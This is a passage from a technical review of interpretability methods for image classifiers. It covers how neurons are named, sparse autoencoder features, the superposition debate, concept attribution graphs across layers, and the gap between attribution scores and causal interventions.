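Researchers name most of these units, however they find them, by looking at the pictures or regions that activate them most and working out what those share. Suppose the nine pictures that activate a neuron most all show dogs on lawns. The neuron might respond to the dogs, the grass, the collars or the sunlight. The pictures establish an association within one dataset, which can't separate features that always occur together in it.

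Even a correct name for what activates a neuron doesn't describe how the neuron affects the output. A neuron could respond only to dogs yet have almost no effect because all its outgoing weights are close to zero. Shi and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a larger activation means a larger role for the concept, and point out that a negative activation can support a class. For example, an activation of −3 with an outgoing weight of −2 adds 6 to the logit. They find names based on what activates a neuron least reliable when the classifier is wrong. If a network calls a wolf a husky, a name taken from the picture's contents does little to explain the husky logit.

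Shi and colleagues' method, MICLIP, learns a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's shared space of images and text. They train the map on 100,000 ImageNet images to place the activations for each image close to both the image and the class the network predicted, so a unit's name reflects the output as well as the input. Because the map is learned from what occurs together, the name alone still shows only a correlation, so they also change the units' values and observe the effect. They check the names' accuracy on the final classification layer, where the correct name for each neuron is its class, since the correct names for units in earlier layers are unknown.

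### Pointwise feature vectors and their receptive fields

Kim, Han and Kwak address one of these gaps, the question of which pixels drive a unit. They start with the pointwise feature vector, which is all the channel values at one position in one layer. The last feature map of ResNet50 has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels, so it contains 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers each. In a vision transformer, each token's vector plays the same role.

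A pointwise feature vector can contain several concepts at once. *Decompose the model* writes each one as a combination of several concept vectors, although it also claims that a pointwise feature vector, unlike a neuron, carries a single coherent concept. To find the concept vectors, Kim and colleagues took 50,000 ImageNet pictures and drew one pointwise feature vector from each, with positions that contributed more to the logit more likely to be chosen. Uniform sampling would have filled the collection with vectors from sky and grass. They then split the collection repeatedly by k-means clustering and used the centre of each cluster as a concept vector.

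The number of concepts is set at eight times the number of channels. For the last block of ResNet50, this gives 16,384 concepts from 50,000 vectors, or about three vectors per concept, so many of the concepts must rest on very few pictures. Naming the concepts also takes some effort. The picture closest to the concept called "rounded cone" shows a folded arm, and the name was chosen after comparing the ten nearest examples.

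To label a vector, both papers use the pixels that produced it in that particular picture. In deep layers, a unit's receptive field often covers the whole image. The instance-specific effective receptive field is instead a heatmap for one internal value, obtained by attributing that value to the pixels. For convolutional networks, Kim, Han and Kwak build it up layer by layer. If the vector v_j is the sum of parts v̂_{i→j} that come from positions i in the layer below, each position gets the share

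$$\mu_{i\to j} = \frac{\langle \hat v_{i\to j},\, v_j\rangle}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}$$

and the receptive field of v_j is the sum of the lower receptive fields, weighted by these shares. Take v_j = (3, 4), with one position contributing (3, 0) and another (0, 4). The shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64, and shares always add up to 1. For transformers the researchers use AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for attention layers.

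A label of this kind is much more informative than a list of strongly activating images. But it is still an attribution, so it depends on the propagation rule just as a heatmap of the logit does.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first. It takes a vector h and computes a much longer list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, from which it has to reconstruct h:

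$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, z + b'$$

Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b and b′ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error, and the other penalises the sum of the feature values. Each column of W_d is a concept vector. Implementations usually fix the length of the columns, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns.

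The penalty shrinks feature values and removes weak features. Suppose h is 3 units along a single column of length 1. The loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the feature value is 2.5 instead of 3, and a feature weaker than 0.5 gets a value of zero. The penalty can also merge features. If "beak" and "feathers" are perpendicular directions that always occur together with strength 1, the penalty is 2λ for two separate features but about 1.41λ for one feature along the diagonal between them. The loss is therefore lower with a single "beak and feathers" feature, even if later layers use the two separately.

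Kim, Han and Kwak trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer that encodes images for comparison with captions and can classify an image by choosing the class name that fits it best. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million image patches and used the Matryoshka design, in which small subsets of the features must also reconstruct the activations by themselves.

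Many of the resulting features were hard to explain by showing the patches where they were active, a problem that rarely arises in convolutional networks. Attention mixes the tokens, so a feature can be active in a token whose own patch has nothing to do with it. Transformers of this kind also have a class token, which summarises the picture and has no position, so there is no patch to show. The researchers' solution, Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE), traces relevance from the feature back through the autoencoder and the transformer to the pixels to find the feature's effective receptive field.

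To test CAFE's rankings of image patches, the researchers added patches to a blank canvas, highest-ranked first, and recorded how quickly the feature's original activation returned. A better ranking restores the activation sooner. CAFE's rankings generally did better than rankings by activation across the layers. Of the attribution methods tested within CAFE, AttnLRP did best, with integrated gradients close behind. This is good evidence that the most active patch in a transformer is often a poor guide to what activates the feature. The test measures whether the highlighted patches are enough to activate the feature, but not what the network does with the feature afterwards.

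In one picture, a feature the researchers named "Despair" is most active on an irrelevant patch of background, but its receptive field covers spilled pills. The active patches for "Three", a feature in layer 22, seem arbitrary, but the receptive fields cover three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. A class-token feature called "Green Image" draws on green regions across the scene.

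The receptive fields make these names much easier to believe, but they don't prove them. Spilled pills could equally suggest medicine or disorder. If "Three" is the right name, the activation should fall when someone removes one of the dogs or adds another, which edited pictures could test directly. The counting is less surprising given that OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes single neurons that appear to count in a convolutional version of CLIP. The researchers found most neurons in that model easy to interpret without an autoencoder.

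### Would another training run find the same features?

A trained network's neurons are fixed, but the features a sparse autoencoder finds in it also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Fel and colleagues reported in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) that autoencoders trained on the activations of large vision models can learn clearly different dictionaries of features from one run to the next.

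For example, suppose that a layer represents curves at every orientation, all equally common, and that the autoencoder has ten features for them. It could place these at 0°, 36°, 72° and so on, or at 18°, 54°, 90° and so on. The loss is the same and nothing in the network favours either set, but only the first includes a 36° feature.

Fel and colleagues make the dictionaries considerably more stable by requiring every concept vector to be a weighted average of activations that occur in the data. A relaxed version allows small departures. A stable dictionary can still be wrong, since a method could return the same misleading features every time. But instability is a serious problem for a global account, because two teams could publish different lists of concepts for the same classifier, each with good reconstruction scores, without either team having made a mistake.

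### Do networks pack unrelated features together?

Researchers accept these difficulties largely because of superposition. Under this hypothesis, a single neuron may help represent several features, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*).

For example, two neurons could represent three features if "beak" had the direction (1, 0), "wheel" (−0.5, 0.87) and "stripes" (−0.5, −0.87), which point as far apart as possible. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only a beak is present, the sums are 1 for beak and −0.5 for the other two, which the ReLU turns into zero, so a feature that occurs alone is read without error. If a beak and a wheel are both present, each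 reads only 0.5, so the scheme works best for features that rarely occur together. The neurons are confusing to interpret separately, because a value of −0.5 in the first could mean a wheel or stripes.

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, a learned dictionary would be the natural tool, since it can also have more features than the layer has neurons. Anthropic (2022) observed that some neurons match clean features of the input while others don't, and that clean ones seemed rare in large language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) then used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a small language model. There is also supporting evidence from vision, where sparse autoencoders trained on InceptionV1's early layers found additional curve detectors that were missing from the well-studied family of neurons.

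However, mixed neurons alone don't establish superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise, the simplest being a rotation. If two neurons represent "beak" as (0.7, 0.7) and "wheel" as (0.7, −0.7), the first neuron responds equally to both, although two neurons can represent two features without superposition.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to establish the original evidence, argued that the field had misread it. Cammarata describes his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as an informal working hypothesis. He now believes that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's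 face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

Cammarata also withdraws the other main piece of evidence, a circuit (a group of connected neurons) in which a car feature appeared to spread over several unrelated dog neurons. The original interpretation was that later neurons would recover the car feature from this combination. He says that nothing in the network does so, and that he knows of no second published example of the right kind.

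Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he finds 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. If that figure is right, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original layer was so confusing, because the improved network was no larger. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the small ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a large network has many for different kinds of car. When he retrained the original architecture, the last layers were still hard to interpret in places, but he found that the least interpretable neurons had broadened to cover neighbouring concepts and were not arbitrary mixtures.

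The number depends heavily on what counts as one meaning. "V shape" is broader than "cat face", and almost any neuron passes if the description is allowed to be broad enough. A fair test would use the description to predict the neuron's response to new pictures, and by that test the pool table and the snail's shell are better evidence than the original grid of cats and cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the essay a solid contribution that is overstated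 in places.

The technical follow-up concerns language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one language model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given short written descriptions of neurons could tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 language models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so an explanation would be long even if every neuron were clear.

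What a neuron responds to can also differ from what it adds to the computation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons in a language model contribute to its output. One neuron responds to two contexts that seem unrelated, a password-cracking program and the writer of a Gospel, but in both it adds the name "John". Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of cases. Vision researchers could apply the same test to the cat-and-car neuron by checking what its outgoing weights do when it responds to a cat.

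Both sides may be right about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects packing in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, but not in the hidden-layer neurons that read from it. She argues that packing everywhere would create too much interference and that compression is more necessary in the residual stream. Her argument is about typical transformers and would need testing in vision models before being accepted there. The token vectors that Kim, Han and Kwak decompose in CLIP are states of the residual stream, so their dictionaries could still be needed even if Cammarata is right about neurons. A global account of a vision transformer might then have to use neurons for one part of each layer and directions for the other.

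## Can attribution between layers trace a whole computation?

Concept graphs are meant to show how the concepts in one layer produce those in the next. A list of concepts for each layer does not show this, whether the concepts are neurons or directions. The graph's nodes are concepts in successive layers, and its edges are attribution scores between them. For example, the edges might lead from a colour in the lowest layer up to a body part and then to "house finch".

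### Graphs of a single class

In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) drew an early graph of this kind for each of the 1,000 classes that InceptionV1 recognises, with channels as the nodes. For each of 1.2 million images, they recorded every channel's highest activation and kept the few channels with the highest values in each layer. They then counted how often each channel was kept for the images of each class.

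Hohman and colleagues connected the channels by splitting each convolution into its parts. Before the ReLU, a channel's feature map is the sum of separate maps, one from each channel in the layer below. The highest value in one of these maps is the strength of that connection for a given image. An edge's weight is the number of images of the class in which the connection is among the five strongest leading into the receiving channel. The full graph has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand edges, so they selected the most important channels with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by their links.

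The graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, has many detectors for fingers, hands and people in its early layers but none for fish or water. Detectors for fish and scales first appear in the sixth of the nine layers. Hohman and colleagues found that most of the training images show a person holding the fish. The graph for "lionfish", which is venomous and rarely held, has no people detectors. They conclude that the network uses people to represent tench. This is plausible, but the counts only show that these channels are strongly active in tench images and feed other strongly active channels. Nobody removed the hands from the images, or the hand detectors from the network, to measure how far the tench logit would fall.

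The counts can also be misleading. Five channels ranked high in many classes although they responded to irrelevant things, such as the frame of the image, so Hohman and colleagues had to exclude them and recompute every graph. Only the largest positive contributions reach the top five, so a channel that suppresses another is unlikely to appear among that channel's inputs.

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, used directions as nodes and gradients for the edges. They take 50 images of one class, cut them into segments by clustering the network's own activations, and run each segment through the network alone. Clustering the results separately in each layer gives the concepts. The edges extend TCAV from logits to concepts. Let v be the concept vector of an earlier concept, q the centre of a later concept's cluster, and f the layers between them. For a segment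 x of the later concept, with activations a(x) in the earlier layer, the score is

$$S(x) = -\nabla_a \lVert f(a(x)) - q \rVert_2 \cdot v$$

The score is positive if slightly more of the earlier concept would bring the activations closer to q. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but its description of a positive score matches this one.) The edge's weight is the share of segments with a positive score. Like a TCAV score, this weight measures how often a concept helps but not how much.

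The evidence is better for the nodes than for the edges. In 50 ImageNet classes, subtracting a concept from the activations reduced accuracy faster than subtracting a random direction. To test the edges, Kowal and colleagues averaged the weights on all paths from a concept to the class and compared this average with the summed class logits of the concept's segments. The two were positively correlated in both VGG16 and a vision transformer. But a sum can grow with the number of segments, so a concept may score high just because it is common. The correlation also doesn't test any individual edge.

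Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to investigate mistakes. In one case, ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheel and handlebars were closest to concepts in the tricycle graph, but from the second of the four layers onwards, the background and a collapsible hood were closest to rickshaw concepts. Kowal and colleagues say only that this "may cause the error", and they did not test it by removing the hood.

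### Generalized Integrated Gradients

In *Decompose the model*, Kim and colleagues wanted quantitative edges between concepts shared by all classes. For each layer of ResNet50, they used the dictionary described earlier. They built it by repeated k-means clustering of one vector per ImageNet image, favoring vectors from positions that contributed more to the output.

To analyse an image, the method has to write each of its pointwise feature vectors x_p as a mixture of concept vectors v_j. Since there are eight times as many concepts as dimensions, countless mixtures would fit. Lasso regression selects one with few concepts by minimising

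$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert x_p - \sum_j u_{pj} v_j \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |u_{pj}|$$

The coefficient u_pj is the amount of concept j at position p, and a larger λ sets more coefficients to zero. A sparse autoencoder makes the same trade-off but learns its dictionary and coefficients together, whereas here the dictionary is already fixed.

Integrated gradients measure the strength of each edge. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post in favour of the method, explains that features in adjacent layers interact non-linearly, so a measure of how strongly they interact has to withstand simple counterexamples. The plain gradient fails on one of these, the flat function described earlier.

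Let a be the earlier layer and b the later one. The method scales the reconstructed activations of layer a from zero to full strength and runs them through the layers in between. At each strength α this gives a vector ω_i(α) at every position i of layer b. The method projects these vectors onto the target concept, which means that it measures how far each one extends in the target's direction v̄_t. The edge from concept q to concept t is then

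$$\mathrm{GIG}(q \to t) = \sum_p u_{pq} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial u_{pq}} \sum_i \langle \omega_i(\alpha), \bar v_t \rangle \, d\alpha$$

Suppose an image contains 1 unit of "red" and 2 units of "round", and the projection onto the target is ReLU(red + round − 1). When both concepts are scaled by α, the projection is ReLU(3α − 1), which stays at zero for the first third of the path and then rises. The average gradient for each concept is 2/3, so "red" gets 0.67 and "round" gets 1.33, which sum to the full projection of 2. But removing "red" would lower the projection by 1 and removing "round" would lower it by 2, so even in this simple case the edges don't equal the effects of removal.

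In the final step, the target is a class's probability rather than its logit, so a concept can have an edge to "house finch" just because it lowers the junco logit.

In the published graph for a house finch and a junco, one path starts at "red" in a lower layer, goes through "bird chest" in the block Layer3.5, and ends at "house finch". Red covers little of the mostly grey image, but the path makes sense because red plumage distinguishes a house finch from a junco. However, the two birds share the concept "bird chest", so its presence alone can't distinguish them. The information about red must reach the class through a different amount of "bird chest" or through other concepts. Readers can't tell which from the graph, because it shows the strength of an edge by thickness and colour, without numbers.

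It also shows only the five most important concepts in each layer and three shared ones. ResNet50 has 512 channels in Layer2.3 and 1,024 in Layer3.0, which give 4,096 and 8,192 concepts. A full graph would need more than 33 million edges between these two blocks.

Kim and colleagues tested the edges on 20 random ImageNet images, using the five most important target concepts. They removed the source concepts one by one, starting with the highest attribution, and recorded the largest projection onto the target at any position. They also tested adding the concepts in the same order. The projection fell much faster during removal and rose much faster during insertion than it did with random orders. During insertion it sometimes exceeded its original value, because the concepts with negative attributions were added last.

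The attribution ranking was compared only with a random order, which is easy to beat. Removing a concept that is absent from an image changes nothing, so a ranking based only on the size of the coefficients would probably beat a random order too. The test images also came from the same 50,000 images as the dictionary. The result shows that the attributions contain some information about which concepts matter, but not that integrated gradients are needed to get it.

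### Cosine alignment and the Interlayer Concept Graph

The projection score causes a problem when edges are joined into a path. An edge into a concept explains the activation's projection onto that concept's vector, while an edge out of it depends on the concept's Lasso coefficient, and the two can disagree when concept vectors overlap. Suppose "bird chest" is (1, 0), "bird belly" is (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (0.8, 0.6). Lasso gives all the weight to "bird belly", but the projection onto "bird chest" is still 0.8, so the graph would have edges into "bird chest" and none out of it.

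The successor, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2026 as *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, reduces this problem. Its edges, called Interlayer Concept Attribution, explain a concept alignment score:

$$S = \sum_i u_{it} \cos(\tilde x_i, v_t)$$

Here x̃_i is the vector that the reconstructed source layer produces at position i of the target layer, and u_it is the target concept's coefficient there. Positions where the coefficient is zero drop out, so "bird chest" in the example would have no incoming edges either.

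Kim and colleagues chose the cosine because it depends only on direction, so differences in scale would not distort the score. For example, if the target vector is (1, 0) and the output is (3, 4), one source concept might contribute (3, 0) and another (0, 4). The output's projection onto the target is 3, all of it from the first concept. The cosine is 0.6, and removing the second concept would raise it to 1. The second concept therefore lowers the cosine, although it doesn't reduce the amount of the target in the output. For the same reason, a negative edge from "wing" to "beak" doesn't necessarily mean that wings suppress beaks.

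Kim and colleagues also ran a better test, comparing integrated gradients with gradient times input, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP on 100 ImageNet images. (DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference state, and SHAP divides credit by a rule from game theory.) With integrated gradients, alignment fell most steeply when concepts were removed and rose fastest when they were added. This supports using integrated gradients in this setting, though its baseline and the removals both set concepts to zero, which may favour it.

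Kim and colleagues then applied the resulting Interlayer Concept Graph to two errors. In one, the network classified a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The graph had two main routes, one from the lower half of the image through concepts such as "striped feline face" and "striped feline legs" to "tiger cat", and the other from the upper half through boxer concepts to "boxer".

In the other case, a small deliberate change to the pixels made the network label a border collie a sea slug. The output for "border collie" was 0.00084, against 0.310 for "sea slug". According to the graph, a "black-white stripe" concept, which came from the dog's fur, combined with a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept to form "sea slug" in a higher layer. The wrinkle concept could be traced to "wrinkle-like shape", "white-black rounded ear" and "white fur", all of which seemed normal for a picture of a collie.

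Both accounts are testable, but Kim and colleagues present them only as qualitative examples. If the wrinkle concept caused the second error, deleting it from the altered image's activations should bring back "border collie", or at least lower the output for "sea slug". In the adversarial case, part of the perturbation's effect may lie in directions that the dictionary can't represent, because the dictionary comes from ordinary photographs.

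The 2024 paper called its drawings causal explanation graphs, but the 2026 paper's description of the framework fits the evidence much better. It calls the framework an "attribution-based proxy" that generates plausible explanations, and says that it does not claim formal causal identification.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from convolutional networks. The 2024 paper studied only ResNet50 and argued that the method should carry over to transformers because a convolution can be seen as a special case of attention. The 2026 paper's interlayer tests and reconstruction errors are also for ResNet50. Its appendix shows graphs for ViT-g-14, a large vision transformer, but reports no corresponding test. The appendix's all-layer graphs scale scores to between 0 and 1 separately for each pair of layers, so equally thick lines at different depths may not represent equal contributions.

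### What the reconstruction loses

Every edge in these graphs describes what the network does with reconstructed activations, because the method replaces the source layer with its mixture of concepts before running the layers above it. In the 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues measured the relative error, the length of the missing part divided by the length of the original vector, for three ways of building the dictionary:

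| ResNet50 block | Repeated k-means | Dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer1.1 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.90 |
| Layer2.0 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
| Layer2.2 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| Layer3.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 1.26 |
| Layer3.2 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.53 |
| Layer3.4 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.46 |
| Layer4.0 | 0.61 | – | 0.51 |
| Layer4.2 | 0.51 | – | 0.48 |

A vector of zeros would have a relative error of exactly 1, so in six of the eight blocks the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is further from the true activation than a vector of zeros would be. Its training may not have failed completely. Training minimises the total squared error, in which long vectors dominate, so short vectors can have very large relative errors. But a graph built on these reconstructions would have little connection to the network's computation in those blocks. Kim and colleagues used k-means for their graphs,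 which was the sensible choice given these figures.

Still, an error of 0.37 to 0.69 is large. Suppose the true activation is (1, 1), the reconstruction is (1, 0.3), and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(second value − 0.5). The relative error is about 0.5, in the middle of the range for k-means. The unit's value is 0.5 in the real network but zero all along the path in the reconstructed one, so every edge through the unit disappears even though the network uses it.

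The missing part could also be mostly noise that later layers ignore. One test is to run the reconstruction through the rest of the network and check whether the classification changes. The 2024 paper partly does this for the block Layer1.0, where the k-means reconstruction with all its concepts in place gave a higher final score than the other two dictionaries. That comparison doesn't establish that the reconstruction is good enough to preserve the classification. A graph could also include the missing part as its own node to show how much of each concept comes from outside the dictionary, but the published formulas leave that part out.

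The reconstructions are also more complex than the drawings suggest. In Layer4.2, only 0.64% of the k-means coefficients are nonzero, but the dictionary has 16,384 concepts, so a single position still uses about 105 of them. The graph shows five for the whole layer, plus any shared ones.

If a drawing leaves out concepts, the effects along its visible paths may not add up to the true total. For example, if "red" contributes 1 unit to each of three concepts, B, E and G, and the logit is B − E + G, then removing "red" lowers the logit by 1. A drawing that includes only the concepts that raise the logit shows two routes, through B and G, with a combined strength of 2. Each edge is correct, but a reader who added up the routes would get twice the true effect.

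Some direct evidence shows how far interlayer edges can be from the effects of an intervention, but it comes from language models. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders that keep only the highest-scoring features and set all others to zero. Suppose only one feature can be kept and two have scores of 1.0 and 0.9. If an intervention lowers the first score to 0.8, the second feature takes its place, so the true values change from (1.0, 0) to (0, 0.9). An attribution graph keeps the original selection and predicts (0.8, 0).

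Li zeroed single features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found that this changed which features were selected in the next layer in 84% of cases. The error in the graph's prediction was typically 0.74 times the size of the true change. Selecting the features again after applying the predicted changes to their scores reduced this ratio to 0.12. Although the corrected graph predicted the features more accurately, it was worse at predicting the model's own output on a test of subject–verb agreement.

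These figures can't be transferred to the vision graphs, which use different scores. But Lasso also selects a few concepts from many, and the concept alignment score treats the target's coefficients as fixed. If removing "red" caused Lasso to replace "bird chest" with a neighbouring concept, the edge wouldn't show it. Repeating the decomposition after each removal would show how often this happens in an image classifier.

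### Which concepts never enter the dictionary

The graph can only show concepts that are in the dictionary, and the dictionary's contents depend on which vectors were sampled. Sampling in proportion to contribution can include backgrounds, because a background that contributes strongly to the output has a good chance of being selected. For example, the hands in the tench photographs would probably be included.

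The sample is very sparse, though. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images include 50 for each class, so each class supplies 50 vectors per layer. Each image therefore supplies a vector from only one of its 49 positions in the last block, and from one of 3,136 in the first stage. If a watermark appears in ten of a class's 50 images and accounts for 2% of the contribution in each, that class would supply an expected 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 watermark vectors, so most likely there would be none. A shortcut that contributes half of the evidence in those ten images would supply about five vectors and might well get its own concept. The dictionary is therefore better suited to common, strong evidence than to weak evidence that occurs in many images.

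Another problem is evidence against a class, because a probability can't be negative. A vector that lowers the logit can enter the sample only if the method uses the size of its contribution and ignores the sign. The sampling also makes the nodes depend on attribution. If the attribution method underestimates a feature, it will be rare in the sample, and later analysis of the edges can't recover it.

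Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) propose different nodes in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They train sparse autoencoders on hidden neurons' contributions to a classifier's output instead of on the neurons' activations, and argue that this reveals causal processes that activations alone can't. Each feature is a pattern of neurons that drive the output together, so it is defined partly by its effect on the output.

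Lasso may also fragment concepts, because it decomposes each position separately. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), sparse autoencoders that treat image patches as independent learn fragmented features, which fail to activate on parts of the object they are supposed to detect. The paper proposes SPATIAL-SAE, which uses neighbouring patches to estimate each patch's features. Its features matched concepts better in DINOv2, a vision transformer. In Lasso, similar fragmentation could spread one wing over several nodes, each with its own weak edges.

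### A local graph in a shared vocabulary

Kim and colleagues describe their account as dataset-wide, which is accurate for the dictionary. Concept 3,320, "bird chest", has the same vector in every image, and anyone can look up the examples closest to it. But the formulas calculate the coefficients and edges from the activations of one image. The foxhound graph in *Decompose the model* explains one photograph, and its caption calls it "a dataset-wide explanation of a single image". The 2026 paper presents the ability to follow evidence through individual images as an advantage over the Visual Concept Connectome.

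Such a graph is a local explanation in a shared vocabulary. It can establish that two images use the same concept, but an edge from "red" to "bird chest" in one house finch doesn't show that the edge exists in other house finches, let alone in robins or red cars. The older methods cover more images but record less about each connection:

| Graph | Edge score | Images behind one graph | Networks |
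|---|---|---|---|
| Hohman and colleagues | Number of images in which the connection is among the five strongest | All training images of a class, about 1,200 | InceptionV1 |
| Kowal and colleagues | Share of segments with a positive gradient | 50 of one class | Several convolutional networks and two transformers |
| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | Contribution to a projection | One or two | ResNet50 |
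| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Contribution to cosine alignment | One or two | ResNet50, with untested graphs for a transformer |

In principle, researchers could calculate the newer scores for many images and report how often each edge is present in a class, along with the average size and spread of its contribution. A plain average wouldn't be enough, because positive and negative contributions would cancel, as they do in the pixel attributions described earlier.

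Calculating the edges into all 16,384 concepts of the last block would take about 330,000 backward passes for one image and one pair of layers, because each target concept needs its own integral and integrated gradients need at least 20 steps or so. Restricting the calculation to concepts present in the image would greatly reduce this number.

Even a small test on the 50 house finches in ImageNet's validation set would be informative. The graph for one of them has an edge from "red" to "bird chest". If that edge also appeared for 45 of the others, it would be reasonable to call it part of how the network recognises the class. If it appeared for six, the path from "red" to "house finch" would describe only the photograph that Kim and colleagues chose.

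## What makes a claim about a network mechanistic rather than correlational?

If the edge from "red" to "bird chest" appeared in all 50 house finches, it would be general, but it would still be an attribution score. Calling that score "mechanistic" wouldn't settle whether it describes a mechanism, because the term has several meanings. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) find four uses of it in interpretability research. Two are cultural and refer to either a particular movement or the field as a whole. The other two are technical. The broader one covers any study of a model's internals, while the narrower one requires a causal claim. Kim and colleagues' concept graphs clearly meet the broad definition. The narrow definition is harder to meet, and even a true causal claim can explain very little about how a network works.

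### Four claims about a wheel unit

Take a classifier that recognises cars and a unit in one of its middle layers that researchers have named "wheel". They could make four claims about it, in order of increasing strength:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is active when the picture contains a wheel | Activations for pictures with and without wheels, including wheels indoors and roads without cars | Whether later layers use the unit |
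| The unit receives a high attribution for "car" | A score from a stated method and baseline | Whether the logit would change by that amount |
| Changing the unit changes the "car" logit | Runs of the network with the unit's value removed or replaced | What the unit does and how later layers use it |
| The unit has a stated role in a sequence of steps | Correct predictions of interventions that nobody used in forming the claim | Pictures and parts of the network that the tests didn't cover |

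The claim about activity is correlational. It fits the definition of a statistically relevant explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), where X explains Y if knowing X changes the probability of Y. Even a perfect wheel detector has no effect on the output if all its outgoing weights are zero.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt three conditions, taken from the philosopher Harding, for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. It must also be possible to make the network misrepresent the property. For example, copying the wheel unit's value from a picture of a car into a picture of a lawn should make the network more likely to treat the lawn as containing a wheel. Testing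 the last two conditions requires interventions. Removing the value tests whether the network needs it, and inserting it tests whether it is enough to produce the effect.

Many studies stop once they have found a component with a causal effect. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises this practice because it leaves the component's operation unspecified, and an incomplete mechanism can give a false sense of understanding. Suppose that silencing the wheel unit lowers the car logit by 2. The unit might pass evidence of wheels to a car detector, or it might suppress a bicycle detector that would otherwise lower the car logit. Both explanations fit the drop of 2, but they predict different results for a further experiment, and a mechanistic claim has to specify which result to expect. If the unit works only by suppressing the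 bicycle detector, then removing the unit should no longer lower the car logit once that detector has been silenced.

### Attribution as an estimate of an intervention

Attribution scores are more than correlations in the data, because an attribution method computes them from the network's own weights and can do so for a single picture. A unit with zero outgoing weights could correlate perfectly with wheels, but its gradient would be zero. The score is still only an estimate, because nobody has made the change whose effect it predicts.

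The relation to a real intervention is easiest to see in activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. Let a be a unit's activation for the first picture and a + δ its activation for the second. M(a) is the logit as a function of this activation, with the rest of the first picture's computation held fixed and the later layers recomputed. The measured effect is

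$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand this difference as a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its slope, its curvature and so on:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta}_{\text{slope}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta}_{\text{curvature}} + \Phi(\delta)$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives at a, and Φ collects everything of higher order. Attribution patching keeps only the slope term, so it is the first-order approximation of activation patching:

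$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

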